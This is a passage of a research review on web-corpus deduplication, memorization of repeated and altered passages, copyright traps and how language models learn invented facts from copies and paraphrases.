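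The team tested the result by training a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens drawn at random from it and averaging the model's scores on standard tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions. The model did little better than one trained on data with all the duplicates left in, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb. The team then removed duplicates from each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, five times as much. A model trained on a sample of that data matched the RefinedWeb model. The team published these comparisons as charts, without the scores.

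An experiment on one snapshot from late 2013 showed that global removal had kept worse text than it deleted. It had kept about 31 billion tokens and deleted about 460 billion. The team removed the duplicates within the deleted text, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on what remained and another on the kept text. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The researchers also read samples and found more advertisements, strings of keywords and badly formatted pages in the kept text.

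This happened because the program processed the newest snapshots first. A good page from 2013 was often still online years later, so the program found it in a newer snapshot and deleted the 2013 version. The pages left in the 2013 snapshot were those that never turned up again, and a page that nobody maintains is more likely to be junk. The corpus still contained one copy of each good page, but good pages made up a smaller share of it. If a useful page appears in 40 snapshots and a page of keywords in one, a random sample of the original data contains the useful page 40 times as often. After global removal, it contains both equally often.

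The team hypothesizes that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. There are roughly 100 snapshots, so a cluster of that size may be a single page saved in every one. The *K2-V2* report gives some support for this reading. Its team looked at clusters from 99 snapshots and found that small ones were typically one document edited over the years, such as a staff list, while those with 1,000 or more documents were mostly disclaimers and terms and conditions.

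In the experiment, this way of removing duplicates globally produced worse data. The result is weaker evidence that global removal is harmful in general, because RefinedWeb was also deduplicated across snapshots, and FineWeb deduplicated by snapshot only matched it. RefinedWeb's cleaning also removed repeated URLs, so a stable page should usually survive there only once. The two corpora use different filters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deduplication scope, but it suggests that a developer can remove repeats across snapshots and still get good data by filtering out the junk. FineWeb's builders thought that more specific filters might suit the rarely repeated pages better than deduplication.

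The FineWeb team also tried milder forms of global removal after cleaning each snapshot. Keeping one page per address left 5.6 trillion tokens. Keeping one occurrence of each repeated line left 4.4 trillion, and two variants of the line rule left 3.7 and 2.9 trillion. Models trained on each of these versions were worse than models trained on the data that kept repeats across snapshots.

The team discusses a weakness shared by all these tests. A sample of 350 billion tokens is less than 2 percent of 20 trillion, so a page with four copies in the corpus had about a 1 in 14 chance of appearing in the sample. The models hardly ever trained on such a page twice. The tests therefore measured the effect of which pages the sample contained, and provide little evidence about how reading each page four times affects a model, as would happen in training on all of FineWeb. In a simulation of the worst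 case, with 100 identical snapshots, nearly every document in a sample of one billion tokens appeared only once, but most documents in a sample of one trillion appeared several times.

Reflection, the company behind the model Beam, avoids this problem by shrinking the available data in proportion when it trains small test models, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Each small model then passes over its data about as many times as the full model will. Otherwise, the small models would train on fresh text while the full model trained on repeats, and the tests could not show whether to choose more text or better text.

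### Counting the copies, then choosing how many to use

If deduplication keeps one copy per snapshot, the number of times a page repeats depends on how many snapshots the crawler saved it in. In the rehydration step, FineWeb2's builders instead chose how many times to repeat each document based on the size of its cluster, which they had recorded next to the surviving document.

To decide which sizes to repeat, the team first trained separate models on documents that had no duplicates, two duplicates, three or four, and so on. This was too slow for more than a thousand languages, so they instead checked what share of documents their quality filters rejected at each cluster size. In French, the filters rejected an above-average share of the documents that had never been repeated and of those repeated most, and the smallest share of moderately repeated documents. Most languages the team checked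 had a similar U-shaped curve, shifted according to the size of the corpus, and the shares agreed closely with the results of the trained models.

The team set the weights from the curve. Documents in clusters of the size that the filters rejected least often appear ten times in the training data. Those in clusters of any size rejected more often than average appear once, and the rest appear between one and ten times. The team tested this weighting on nine languages, from French to Swahili, and found that it generally improved the models, including in languages where removing duplicates had helped little or not at all. The models were small, at 1.46 billion parameters, and the team acknowledges that its training runs were short.

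An earlier dataset, TxT360, used fixed weights instead, according to *FineWeb2*. Documents with 2 to 5 duplicates appear three times, those with 6 to 100 five times, those with 101 to 1,000 eight times, and those with more than 1,000 ten times. The FineWeb2 team objects that these weights fit only a corpus of a particular size, since clusters of duplicates are smaller in a smaller corpus, and that they favour the most copied documents, which FineWeb2's filters rejected unusually often.

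TxT360's weights would reverse the earlier result for the imagined publishers. The single page saved in 20 snapshots would appear five times, the text on the 150 mirrors saved once would appear eight times, and the text on the long-lived mirrors would appear ten times. The scheme doesn't distinguish a page that lasted from a page that someone copied, because both add to the same count. FineWeb2's method doesn't distinguish them either, but a cluster of 3,000 documents would probably fall in the size range that its filters reject most, and so appear only once.

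### Pipelines that remove repeats everywhere

The K2-V2 developers, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, also created TxT360. They removed duplicates across the whole dataset so that any repetition in training would be deliberate.

The pipeline started with 48.83 billion documents. The first pass removed exact duplicates, about 17 percent of the total, using a Bloom filter, a compact record of the texts already seen that needs a fixed amount of memory and occasionally mistakes a new text for an old one. The near-duplicate pass then covered all 99 snapshots together with the curated sources, such as Wikipedia and court opinions. Before comparing documents, the program lowercased the text and removed punctuation, so copies that differed only in those ways would match. From each cluster it kept a curated document over a web page, and a newer page over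 an older one. If a state broadcaster's article had been saved 20 times, only the latest copy would therefore remain.

The team then repeats selected documents. It follows TxT360 in using duplicate counts, but considers them only an indirect sign of quality and recommends the number of years a document has stayed online as a simple and effective one. TxT360's count can confuse a page that has been up for eight years with 150 mirrors that appeared and vanished in one month, but by years online the page scores eight and the mirrors score one at most. Duplicate counts may also miss letter-for-letter copies if the program removes them before it starts counting clusters.

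Reflection removes repeats within each source and again across the whole training mixture, then repeats pages based only on their quality. It sorted its English web pages into 20 quality tiers and kept the top nine, which held 45 percent of the tokens. In its tests, repeating the best of those pages more often was about 10 percent more compute-efficient than sampling the kept pages evenly. Under this scheme, a page that stayed online for ten years is repeated more often only if the quality classifier rates it highly.

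The Olmo 3 pipeline falls between the two approaches because it removed exact duplicates and then searched for near-duplicates within each of 32 shards. If the 59 percent that Li and colleagues found holds beyond state media, more than half of repeat captures are identical, and the exact pass would remove them. The rest, which have a changed menu or footer, could survive in more than one shard.

Reprinting an article on many sites in the same month therefore gains its publisher little in any of these pipelines, except under a weighting scheme like TxT360's. Leaving it online for years helps the publisher a lot in FineWeb, somewhat in K2-V2 and not at all in Beam.

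All of these are open projects. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots publish far less. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, developers often treat their methods for curating training data as a trade secret, including some who release their models, such as the developers of Llama 3 and Mixtral. The paper's survey of earlier corpora lists MinHash for OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, as the companies reported, but gives no scope for either. It could not identify the method used for GPT-2's data. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, and a company that crawls continuously may have no snapshots to divide its corpus by. It is not public whether a page that has been online for ten years counts once or many times in their models.

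## Planted sentences: exact copies, altered copies and memorization

Cleaning leaves some repeats in almost every corpus, and several developers add more on purpose. How much those copies help a publisher depends on how a model's memory of a passage grows with the number of copies. Early studies counted copies already in a corpus and tested what the model had memorized. Later studies planted passages in a corpus a chosen number of times and then trained a model on it.

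### Copies that were already in the corpus

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how much text language models copied word for word from their training data. Most of their models had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters and had trained on OpenWebText, a 39-gigabyte web corpus. The researchers counted how many times each run of 100 characters appeared in the corpus. They then had the models generate text without a prompt, counted how often each run came out, and scaled the result to an amount of text equal to the corpus. A model that simply replayed its training data would produce a run that appeared ten times in the corpus ten times as often as a run that appeared once.

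The real models produced it about 1,000 times as often. Over that range the output grew roughly with the cube of the number of copies, so doubling the copies raised it about eightfold. The models almost never reproduced passages that occurred only once. The relationship had the same shape for longer runs of characters, and larger models copied more at every number of copies. Doubling the number of training passes over the data roughly tripled the output, whatever the number of copies.

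The researchers also compared two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4, one on the original corpus and one on the version without repeated 50-token passages. In a million texts from each, the second model reproduced about one-twentieth as much training text as the first. Lee and colleagues had reported a roughly tenfold drop, but the two teams counted differently.

A model may have memorized a passage that it never produces unprompted. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, therefore gave models the start of a training passage and checked whether they continued with exactly the right 50 tokens. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have up to 6 billion parameters and were trained on The Pile. Because a random sample would contain hardly any heavily copied passages, they sorted passages into narrow bands by number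 of copies, from 2 to about 900, and drew 1,000 from each band for each passage length.

Each doubling of the number of copies added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of passages that the models could complete. The models completed only a small share of the passages that had few copies. Longer prompts also raised the share, with the largest model completing 33 percent of the test passages after a 50-token prompt and 65 percent after a 450-token prompt. As a check, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on other data. It completed about 6 percent, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. So most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memory rather than good guessing.

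The two curves have different shapes because the number of times a model outputs a passage can keep growing, while the share of passages it can complete cannot exceed 100 percent.

Both studies relied on repeats already in the data, and text that appears 800 times differs from text that appears twice in more than the number of copies. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a publisher's footer, which appears in all its books, and a passage from a single book that appears several times in the corpus. If a model memorizes the footer better, the cause may be the number of copies, the kind of text or its surroundings. Researchers can separate these by assigning the number of copies at random.

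### Copyright traps

Meeus and colleagues planted unique passages in books, then tested whether the finished language model showed signs of having trained on them. Mapmakers used to catch copying in a similar way, by drawing in a street that didn't exist and looking for it on rivals' maps.

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a given passage. The tester computes the model's loss on the passage, which measures how badly the model predicts it token by token. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text, but it may only mean that the text is easy to predict. To correct for this, the tester can divide the loss by that of a second model that never trained on the passage. A low ratio means that the first model predicts the passage better than expected for a model that hasn't seen it.

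Tests of whether a passage was in the training data are usually judged by their AUC (area under the curve). If every passage from the training data is paired with every passage from outside it, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the test scores the training passage as more familiar. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When Kandpal and colleagues tested text that their models had generated, the AUC reached 0.90 for passages with many copies in the training data and stayed close to 0.5 for passages with one.

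Meeus and colleagues worked with the developers of CroissantLLM, an English and French model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens. They took public-domain books and inserted a trap, a computer-generated passage of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 random places in each. Each combination of length and copy count covered 500 books, and the team compared those traps with 500 similar passages that the model had never seen. The model trained on the books twice, so it saw a trap with 1,000 copies 2,000 times. The table gives the AUC for the ratio test, which worked best overall.

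| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

With groups of 500, chance alone moves an AUC by about 0.02 in either direction, so most of these values are hard to tell from guessing. A 50-token trap could not be reliably detected after 100 copies. The researchers suspected that the model might be treating the traps as noise because they were unrelated to the books around them, so they repeated 50-token excerpts from the books 100 times. The AUC was 0.49.

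The one clear success used 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap, or 100,000 tokens in total. The average book in the collection had 98,000 tokens, so the traps would have roughly doubled its length. Meeus and colleagues concede that few book authors could do this and suggest that online publishers might spread a trap over many articles.

Less predictable traps were easier to detect. For 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to 0.8 for the least. The paper also shows that passages with more copies in The Pile tend to be more predictable, and concludes that they must be easier to memorize, though its own experiment suggests the opposite. But predictable text is easier to complete whether or not the model has seen it, as GPT-2's 6 percent shows, so predictability could have distorted the earlier curves in either direction.

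Removing duplicate documents would not remove the traps, because every book is different. Exact-substring deduplication, with its usual 50-token minimum, would remove the longer ones. It would miss the 25-token traps, but those were barely detectable even with 1,000 copies, so it would remove all the traps that worked. Meeus and colleagues expected few developers to run it, because of the cost and the risk of harming the model, but the Olmo 3 team did.

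### Copies spread through a whole corpus

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly what a moderate number of copies does. The team trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each size, they trained one model on the plain corpus and one on the same corpus with book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions planted in it. They randomly assigned each planted item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though smaller sets of items used fewer of these levels. They first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the planted items, so the counts should be close to exact.

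The table gives the AUC for the largest model, using the plain loss as the score and the items with no copies for comparison.

| Planted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

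This test barely detects text that appears once but clearly detects text that appears 64 times, and most of the change comes between 4 and 64 copies. English state media pages in FineWeb average 3.8 articles per address, which is at the low end, where the trace is faint. Developers who repeat selected pages seven or ten times move them into the range where each extra copy has a larger effect.

These results look very different from those for the traps, where 100 copies were barely detectable. Corpus size doesn't explain the difference. A 1,000-copy trap appeared once in every 1.5 billion tokens of CroissantLLM's training, and a 64-copy passage once in every 8 billion tokens of Hubble's, yet Hubble's passage was far easier to detect. The Hubble model has six times as many parameters, which helps. Where the copies were placed may also matter. CroissantLLM trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens,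 and in an average book with 1,000 copies of a long trap, one sequence would contain about ten of them. After the first copy, the model could predict the rest by copying from a few lines earlier, and would learn little from them. Wei and colleagues never put more than one planted item in a Hubble training sequence. Copies of an article on different websites are more like Hubble's, because they usually reach the model in separate documents.

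The two 8-billion-parameter Hubble models trained on the same planted items with the same number of copies, but the one trained on 500 billion tokens memorized them less than the one trained on 100 billion. So a fixed number of copies has less effect as the corpus grows. Meta's Llama 3 models trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble run. However, larger models memorize text from fewer copies, which has the opposite effect, and the Hubble results can't show how the two effects balance in a model of commercial size.

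Memorization also depends on when the copies appear in training. In one set of 1-billion-parameter models, planted items that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory by the end. The models memorized the same items more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Developers commonly shuffle their pretraining data, so a publisher has little control over when a copy appears.

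### Passages with a few words changed

Real copies often differ slightly, so a search for exact matches can miss them. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested how much these fuzzy duplicates add to a model's memory of the original. They generated 100 passages of 100 tokens each. For each passage, they planted the original and nine altered copies in one book, replacing some tokens in each copy at random positions. They then took the finished model CroissantLLM, trained it for one more pass on these books, and measured how well the ratio test could recognise the originals.

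| What the book contained | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Original plus nine copies with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| Original plus nine copies with 8 tokens changed | 0.84 |
| Original plus nine copies with 16 tokens changed | 0.78 |
| Original plus nine copies with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| Original only | 0.59 |

Even with a third of the tokens changed, the score stayed clearly above 0.59, which is about where all the middle rows would be if the altered copies had added nothing. The researchers call this mosaic memory because the model builds up the original from overlapping pieces of different texts.

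The high scores depend on the setting. When the same model's original training data included ten exact copies of a 100-token trap, the AUC was only 0.55. In the later experiment, the copies were spread among 8.7 million tokens instead of 3 trillion, and were among the last things the model trained on. The team also chose unpredictable passages, which are easier to detect. Shilov and colleagues argue that the comparison between altered and exact copies still holds, and they found the same ordering when they changed the learning rate, which sets how strongly a model adjusts to each piece of text.

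### What an altered copy is worth

AUC can't go above 1, so it doesn't rise by the same amount with each added copy, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.87 is hard to translate into a number of copies. In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye solved this by also training models on one to ten exact copies and using the resulting AUCs as a scale for the altered copies. If the original and nine altered copies give the same AUC as seven exact copies, the nine altered copies are equivalent to six exact ones, because one of the seven stands for the original. Each altered copy then counts as about 0.67 of an exact copy.

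The paper's abstract gives a value of up to 0.8, but this holds only for light edits. When the researchers replaced 10 of the 100 tokens with plausible alternatives, each altered copy was worth 0.60 to 0.65, depending on the model. They tested four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, from EleutherAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and got similar values for all of them. The table shows results for EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

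| How the copy differs from the original | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| Order of one token pair in ten reversed | 0.53 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
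| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The paraphrases were worth less than many garbled copies. A passage with 15 random substitutions, which scrambled its meaning, was worth 0.43, more than any paraphrase. Paraphrases were also worth more when they shared more four-token runs with the original. Llama 3's versions shared 8 on average and GPT-4o's shared 29. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memorization depends mostly on wording and only slightly on meaning. They add that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

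Imperial College London's press summary, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), puts the value at 60 to 80 percent for 10 percent modification. It also says that "partially modified or reworded" text can count for nearly as much as exact copies, but the measured value for text that another model had reworded was between 13 and 34 percent.

Suppose the invented article appears on 100 websites and three altered reprints survive deduplication, each with one token in ten changed. Together they would have about the same effect on memorization as two exact copies. In a corpus the size of Hubble's, two copies cause almost no memorization, so the altered reprints would matter only if many more of them survived.

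### How many altered copies there are

Some passages in training data have thousands of altered copies. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose builders had removed near-duplicate documents but not repeated passages. They chose 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each. On average, each passage also had about 3,000 altered copies within 10 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. (The paper defines an edit as a change to one character, but its figures treat it as a change to one token.) Many of the copies come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that change only the name and a few details. The counts are estimates scaled up from a scan of 5 percent of the corpus, and they don't describe ordinary text because the researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated passages.

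If each altered copy has 0.6 to 0.8 of the effect of an exact copy, 3,000 altered copies would have about twice the effect of the 1,000 exact ones. This assumes that thousands of copies add up in the same way as ten, which the experiments didn't test. A search for exact 50-token matches would leave an average of about 2,500 altered copies within 20 edits of each passage. The search can therefore delete every exact copy of a passage and still leave many altered copies that the model can learn it from.

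The 2024 version of the study found that, in a sample of The Pile, nearly 30 percent of repeated 100-token passages had at least one further version with no more than four tokens changed. For one passage in ten, such versions outnumbered the exact copies. A passage that Carlini and colleagues counted in 2022 as having 32 copies may in effect have had 60 or more, so some of the memorization they attributed to exact repeats may have come from near-copies.

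### Recognising a passage and using it

Membership inference can detect memorization too weak to make a model repeat a text word for word. In one of the Hubble models with 8 billion parameters, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss on that passage, but it took 16 copies before the model continued passages word for word more often than a model that had never seen them. After 16 copies of an invented biography, the version of that model trained on the smaller corpus could almost always fill in a missing detail if the prompt supplied the rest of the biography, but it succeeded much less often if the prompt gave only the person's name.

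None of the trap experiments asked a model whether anything in the passages was true, and Hubble's test questions show that training on a question in one format can fail to help a model answer it in another. Wei and colleagues planted items from WinoGrande, a test in which a model fills a blank with one of two words, along with the correct answers. They planted some items as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When tested in the other format, the model did worse on these items than on items it had never seen. For items planted as multiple-choice questions, accuracy on the completed-sentence version fell as the number of copies rose.

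## Invented facts: learning from copies and from paraphrases

Hubble's planted test questions showed that a model can store a text without being able to use what it says. Several teams have studied this by inventing facts, which a model can't have learned anywhere else, and planting them in training data either as identical copies or in different words. They then test the model in wording it hasn't seen. Deduplication already removes most copies of an article and keeps differently worded ones. If varied wording also teaches a model better, a campaign that publishes identical copies has a second disadvantage.

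### Biographies of people who don't exist

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then taught the models to answer questions about some of the people and tested them on the others. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, sum up the result: varied wording raised recall of the facts from 9.7 percent to 96.6 percent. (This team, at the University of Pennsylvania, is not the Lee team that cleaned C4.)

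The models that had read each biography in only one wording had still memorized the text, but they had tied the facts to the details that came before them rather than to the person's name. If a biography gives the birth date, then the university, then the employer, the model reaches the employer having just read a birth date and a university that almost nobody else in the data shares. It can predict the employer from those as easily as from the name. But a question such as "Who does Anna Weir work for?" contains only the name, without the birth date or university.

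Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of this inside the models. After training on one wording, a model's internal activations at a person's name held little information about other facts about that person. When the wording and sentence order varied, the name was the only reliable clue to those facts, and the activations there did carry them. *Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) cites a related weakness, the reversal curse, as another reason why models need several formulations of a fact. A model that has read only "A is B" struggles to learn that B is A.

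Allen-Zhu and Li also found that adding questions and answers about some facts to the pretraining text improved recall of other facts. Adding them only later, during instruction training, did not, so developers can't easily fix poor recall after pretraining. But these models were trained only on text about invented people, whereas a model trained on web text sees each fact among billions of unrelated pages.

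### Ten exposures during ordinary pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used a setup closer to the way developers train real models. They chose OLMo, an earlier Allen Institute model, because the institute publishes its partly trained versions and the exact order of its training data. They resumed training from three checkpoints, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and added passages that GPT-4 had written about fictional subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, led by a politician called Zorgon.

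The experiment used 120 passages, 40 in each of three conditions. In the duplication condition, the model was trained on each passage ten times, once every 100 training steps. In the paraphrase condition, it was trained on the original and nine rewordings on the same schedule. In the third condition, it was trained on each passage once. Training then continued for 1,500 steps on ordinary data. A training step is one update of the model's parameters based on one batch of text, here 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens. Each passage took up part of one sequence.

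To test what the model had learned, the researchers wrote 15 incomplete sentences per passage and measured the probability the model assigned to the right ending. Five were copied from the passage to test memorization. Five reworded those sentences but kept the same endings, to test what the researchers call semantic generalization. The other five were meant to test compositional generalization by requiring several of the passage's facts at once. For instance, one passage mentions embassies on Jupiter's moons and, separately, a pact with Ganymede, and the model has to name the agreement that came out of diplomacy with those moons. But one of the compositional tests, about the democratic system of Mars, only rewords a single sentence.

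Each time the model read a passage, the probability of the right endings jumped and then fell again. The jump was largest for copied sentences, smaller for reworded ones and smallest for those that combined facts. In all three tests, reading identical copies produced bigger jumps than reading paraphrases. The average jump was largest when the model read a passage only once, but only because a model gains most from its first reading, and the averages for the other two conditions include nine later readings. By the 2,000th step, the probability was about the same after ten copies as after ten paraphrases.

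To measure forgetting, the researchers calculated the share of the gain that remained t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ₀) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of the right ending, and ℓ₀ is its value before the model first read the passage. R falls nearly linearly with the logarithm of t, so a single slope describes the rate of forgetting. A slope of 0.25 means the model loses a quarter of its gain each time the number of steps since the last exposure grows tenfold. The paper gives slopes for the two repeated conditions but not for passages the model read once.

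| Test sentence | Condition | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the passage | Copies | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| | Paraphrases | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Reworded | Copies | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| | Paraphrases | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Combining facts | Copies | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| | Paraphrases | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The model forgot paraphrased passages more slowly in seven of the nine comparisons, equally fast in one and faster in one. Chang and colleagues use this to explain why deduplicated data makes better models. The effect is small, though. Their fitted lines imply that 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the 7-billion-parameter model had kept between 30 and 44 percent of its gain in every condition. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no consistent pattern. The passages also differed between conditions, which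 may explain some of the difference.

Copies probably look better at first because ten identical texts push the same predictions in the same direction ten times. This also helps on the reworded test sentences, which share names and endings with the original. Paraphrases spread the same training over different wordings that have the fact in common. This fits the finding that after training on paraphrases, the model improved almost as much on reworded sentences as on copied ones, whereas after training on copies it improved most on the exact text. The researchers argue that copies placed close together make a model more likely to recite a passage than to use the information in it.

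### How far apart exposures can be

If the model forgets everything it gained from one exposure before the next, it can't accumulate knowledge of the fact. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that still allows accumulation the learnability threshold, and estimate it by extending their fitted lines to zero. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the estimate for copied sentences is about 105 billion tokens after training on identical copies and 235 billion after training on paraphrases. For sentences that combine facts, the estimates are about 210 billion and 760 billion, respectively. For reworded sentences, they are nearly the same, at 95 billion after copies and 87 billion after paraphrases.

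These estimates give only a sense of scale, because they extrapolate far beyond 1,500 steps, which cover only 6.3 billion tokens, and the researchers warn that the real threshold varies from fact to fact. If the invented article appeared ten times, evenly spread, in a corpus the size of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, it would appear once every 1.5 trillion tokens. That interval is longer than any threshold the researchers estimated for the 7-billion-parameter model. Shortening it to 100 billion tokens would take 150 exposures. A larger model might need fewer, because the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one.

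### Twenty copies or forty paraphrases

Ten exposures may be too few to show any harm from repetition. Lee, Huang and colleagues went further and used real documents instead of invented ones. They collected research papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the training data for the OLMo-2 models ended, and searched that data to confirm the documents were absent. They then continued training OLMo-2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Every batch included the documents, and general web text filled the rest. They tested the models on sentences whose endings a document stated outright and sentences whose endings it only implied.

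The researchers tested paraphrasing with six documents. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained with batches of 64 sequences, got better at the implied facts for about the first 20 exposures to the original text, then levelled off and got sharply worse. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, in which a model fits particular texts so closely that it does worse on anything else. When the training cycled through the original and nine paraphrases, the model kept improving until about 40 exposures. Paraphrases helped in this way only in models of 7 billion parameters or more, and they slightly harmed the 1-billion-parameter model.

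The benefit of paraphrasing also depended on batch size. With 256 sequences per batch, repeating the original worked almost as well as paraphrasing for implied facts. For stated facts, paraphrasing helped the larger models when batches were small, but at 256 sequences, repeating the original worked better for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Lee, Huang and colleagues use this to reconcile the two earlier experiments. A model makes one update per batch, based on all the text in it. In a small batch, a repeated document accounts for much of the update, so the model soon overfits to its wording. In a large batch, unrelated text dilutes the document's influence. This reduces overfitting in much the same way as paraphrasing, so combining paraphrasing with large batches adds little. Allen-Zhu and Li, who found a very large benefit from paraphrasing,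 used batches of 96 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 49,000 tokens. Chang and colleagues used batches 85 times as large. The Pennsylvania team says Chang and colleagues found that paraphrasing made learning worse, but this overstates the result, since copies and paraphrases ended at about the same level.

But batch size can't be the whole explanation. Chang and colleagues also ran their experiment with batches of 128 sequences, which contain the same number of tokens as the Pennsylvania team's batches of 64 longer sequences. If batch size explained everything, paraphrases should have had a clear advantage there, but the difference in forgetting almost vanished. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the slope for copied sentences was 0.31 in both conditions.

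The likely reason is the schedule. Chang and colleagues gave the model each passage ten times, 100 steps apart, while Lee, Huang and colleagues gave it each document at every step. Ten copies would be too spread out to do damage. On this reading, the damage depends on how much of the model's recent training consists of the same text, and a small batch is only one way to raise that share. This remains a guess, because none of these teams varied the spacing while holding everything else fixed. If it is right, paraphrases protect against a kind of overfitting that a single web article is very unlikely to cause.

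### Rewording a text and explaining it

Lee, Huang and colleagues focused on what they call auxiliary views, new texts that convey the same knowledge in another form. For each document, they had a language model write blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages. They compared these with copies and paraphrases, keeping the number of training tokens on each subject the same in every condition.

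In the most realistic version, the researchers resumed training OLMo-2 7B with its original data and settings, in batches of 1,024 sequences. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions after 100 steps.

| What the model read | Stated facts | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
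| The original, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference, but the auxiliary views helped with both kinds of question, even though they contained the exact wording of only a third of the answers to the factual tests, compared with 70 percent for the originals. However, a model that had read only auxiliary views did worse than one that had read the original at completing a sentence with the document's own phrase. The benefit of auxiliary views appeared at 7 billion parameters and grew with model size. Adding them to paraphrases also helped models from Alibaba, Meta and Google.

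The researchers suggest that explanations build a broader understanding, to which the model can attach individual facts. As evidence, they report that the models' weights changed less when auxiliary views replaced some of the paraphrases. They take this as a sign that the model was storing something more general, but the smaller change could have other causes. They also found the same growth with model size using explanations written by people, but they tested only two documents and call the result suggestive.

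If a publisher has software reword one article 100 times, the result resembles the paraphrase condition. An encyclopedia entry, a forum answer and a travel guide that all give 1931 as the year the bridge opened are closer to auxiliary views. The experiments suggest that a model learns more from texts like these than from rewordings.

### When paraphrasing adds little or does harm

Some studies find that models gain hardly anything from varied wording. Ovadia and colleagues made up 23 companies and had GPT-4o write an overview, a product catalogue and a financial report for each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on these documents and then on general instruction examples, and asked it open-ended questions about the companies. The model answered 4.2 percent correctly after training on the original documents. Rewriting each document 100 times, with ten different prompts, raised the score only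 to 17.7 percent. For Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the score rose from 9.4 to 13.3 percent.

On questions that required facts from several news articles, paraphrasing lowered Llama's score from 45.0 to 41.2 percent and raised Phi-4's from 33.4 to 36.7 percent. The changes are about the same size and in opposite directions, so they are weak evidence that paraphrasing helps or harms this kind of reasoning.

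Another method did much better with the same invented companies. The researchers extracted every fact separately, named the company in each one, reworded it several times and turned the versions into questions and answers. Llama then scored 81.8 percent and Phi-4 86.2 percent. This fits what Allen-Zhu and Li found inside their models. A reworded financial report presumably still names the company near the top and lists the figures further down, so even 100 versions may do little to tie each figure to the name. Repeating the name next to every fact ties them together directly. Training on questions and answers probably helped too, since it resembles the test.

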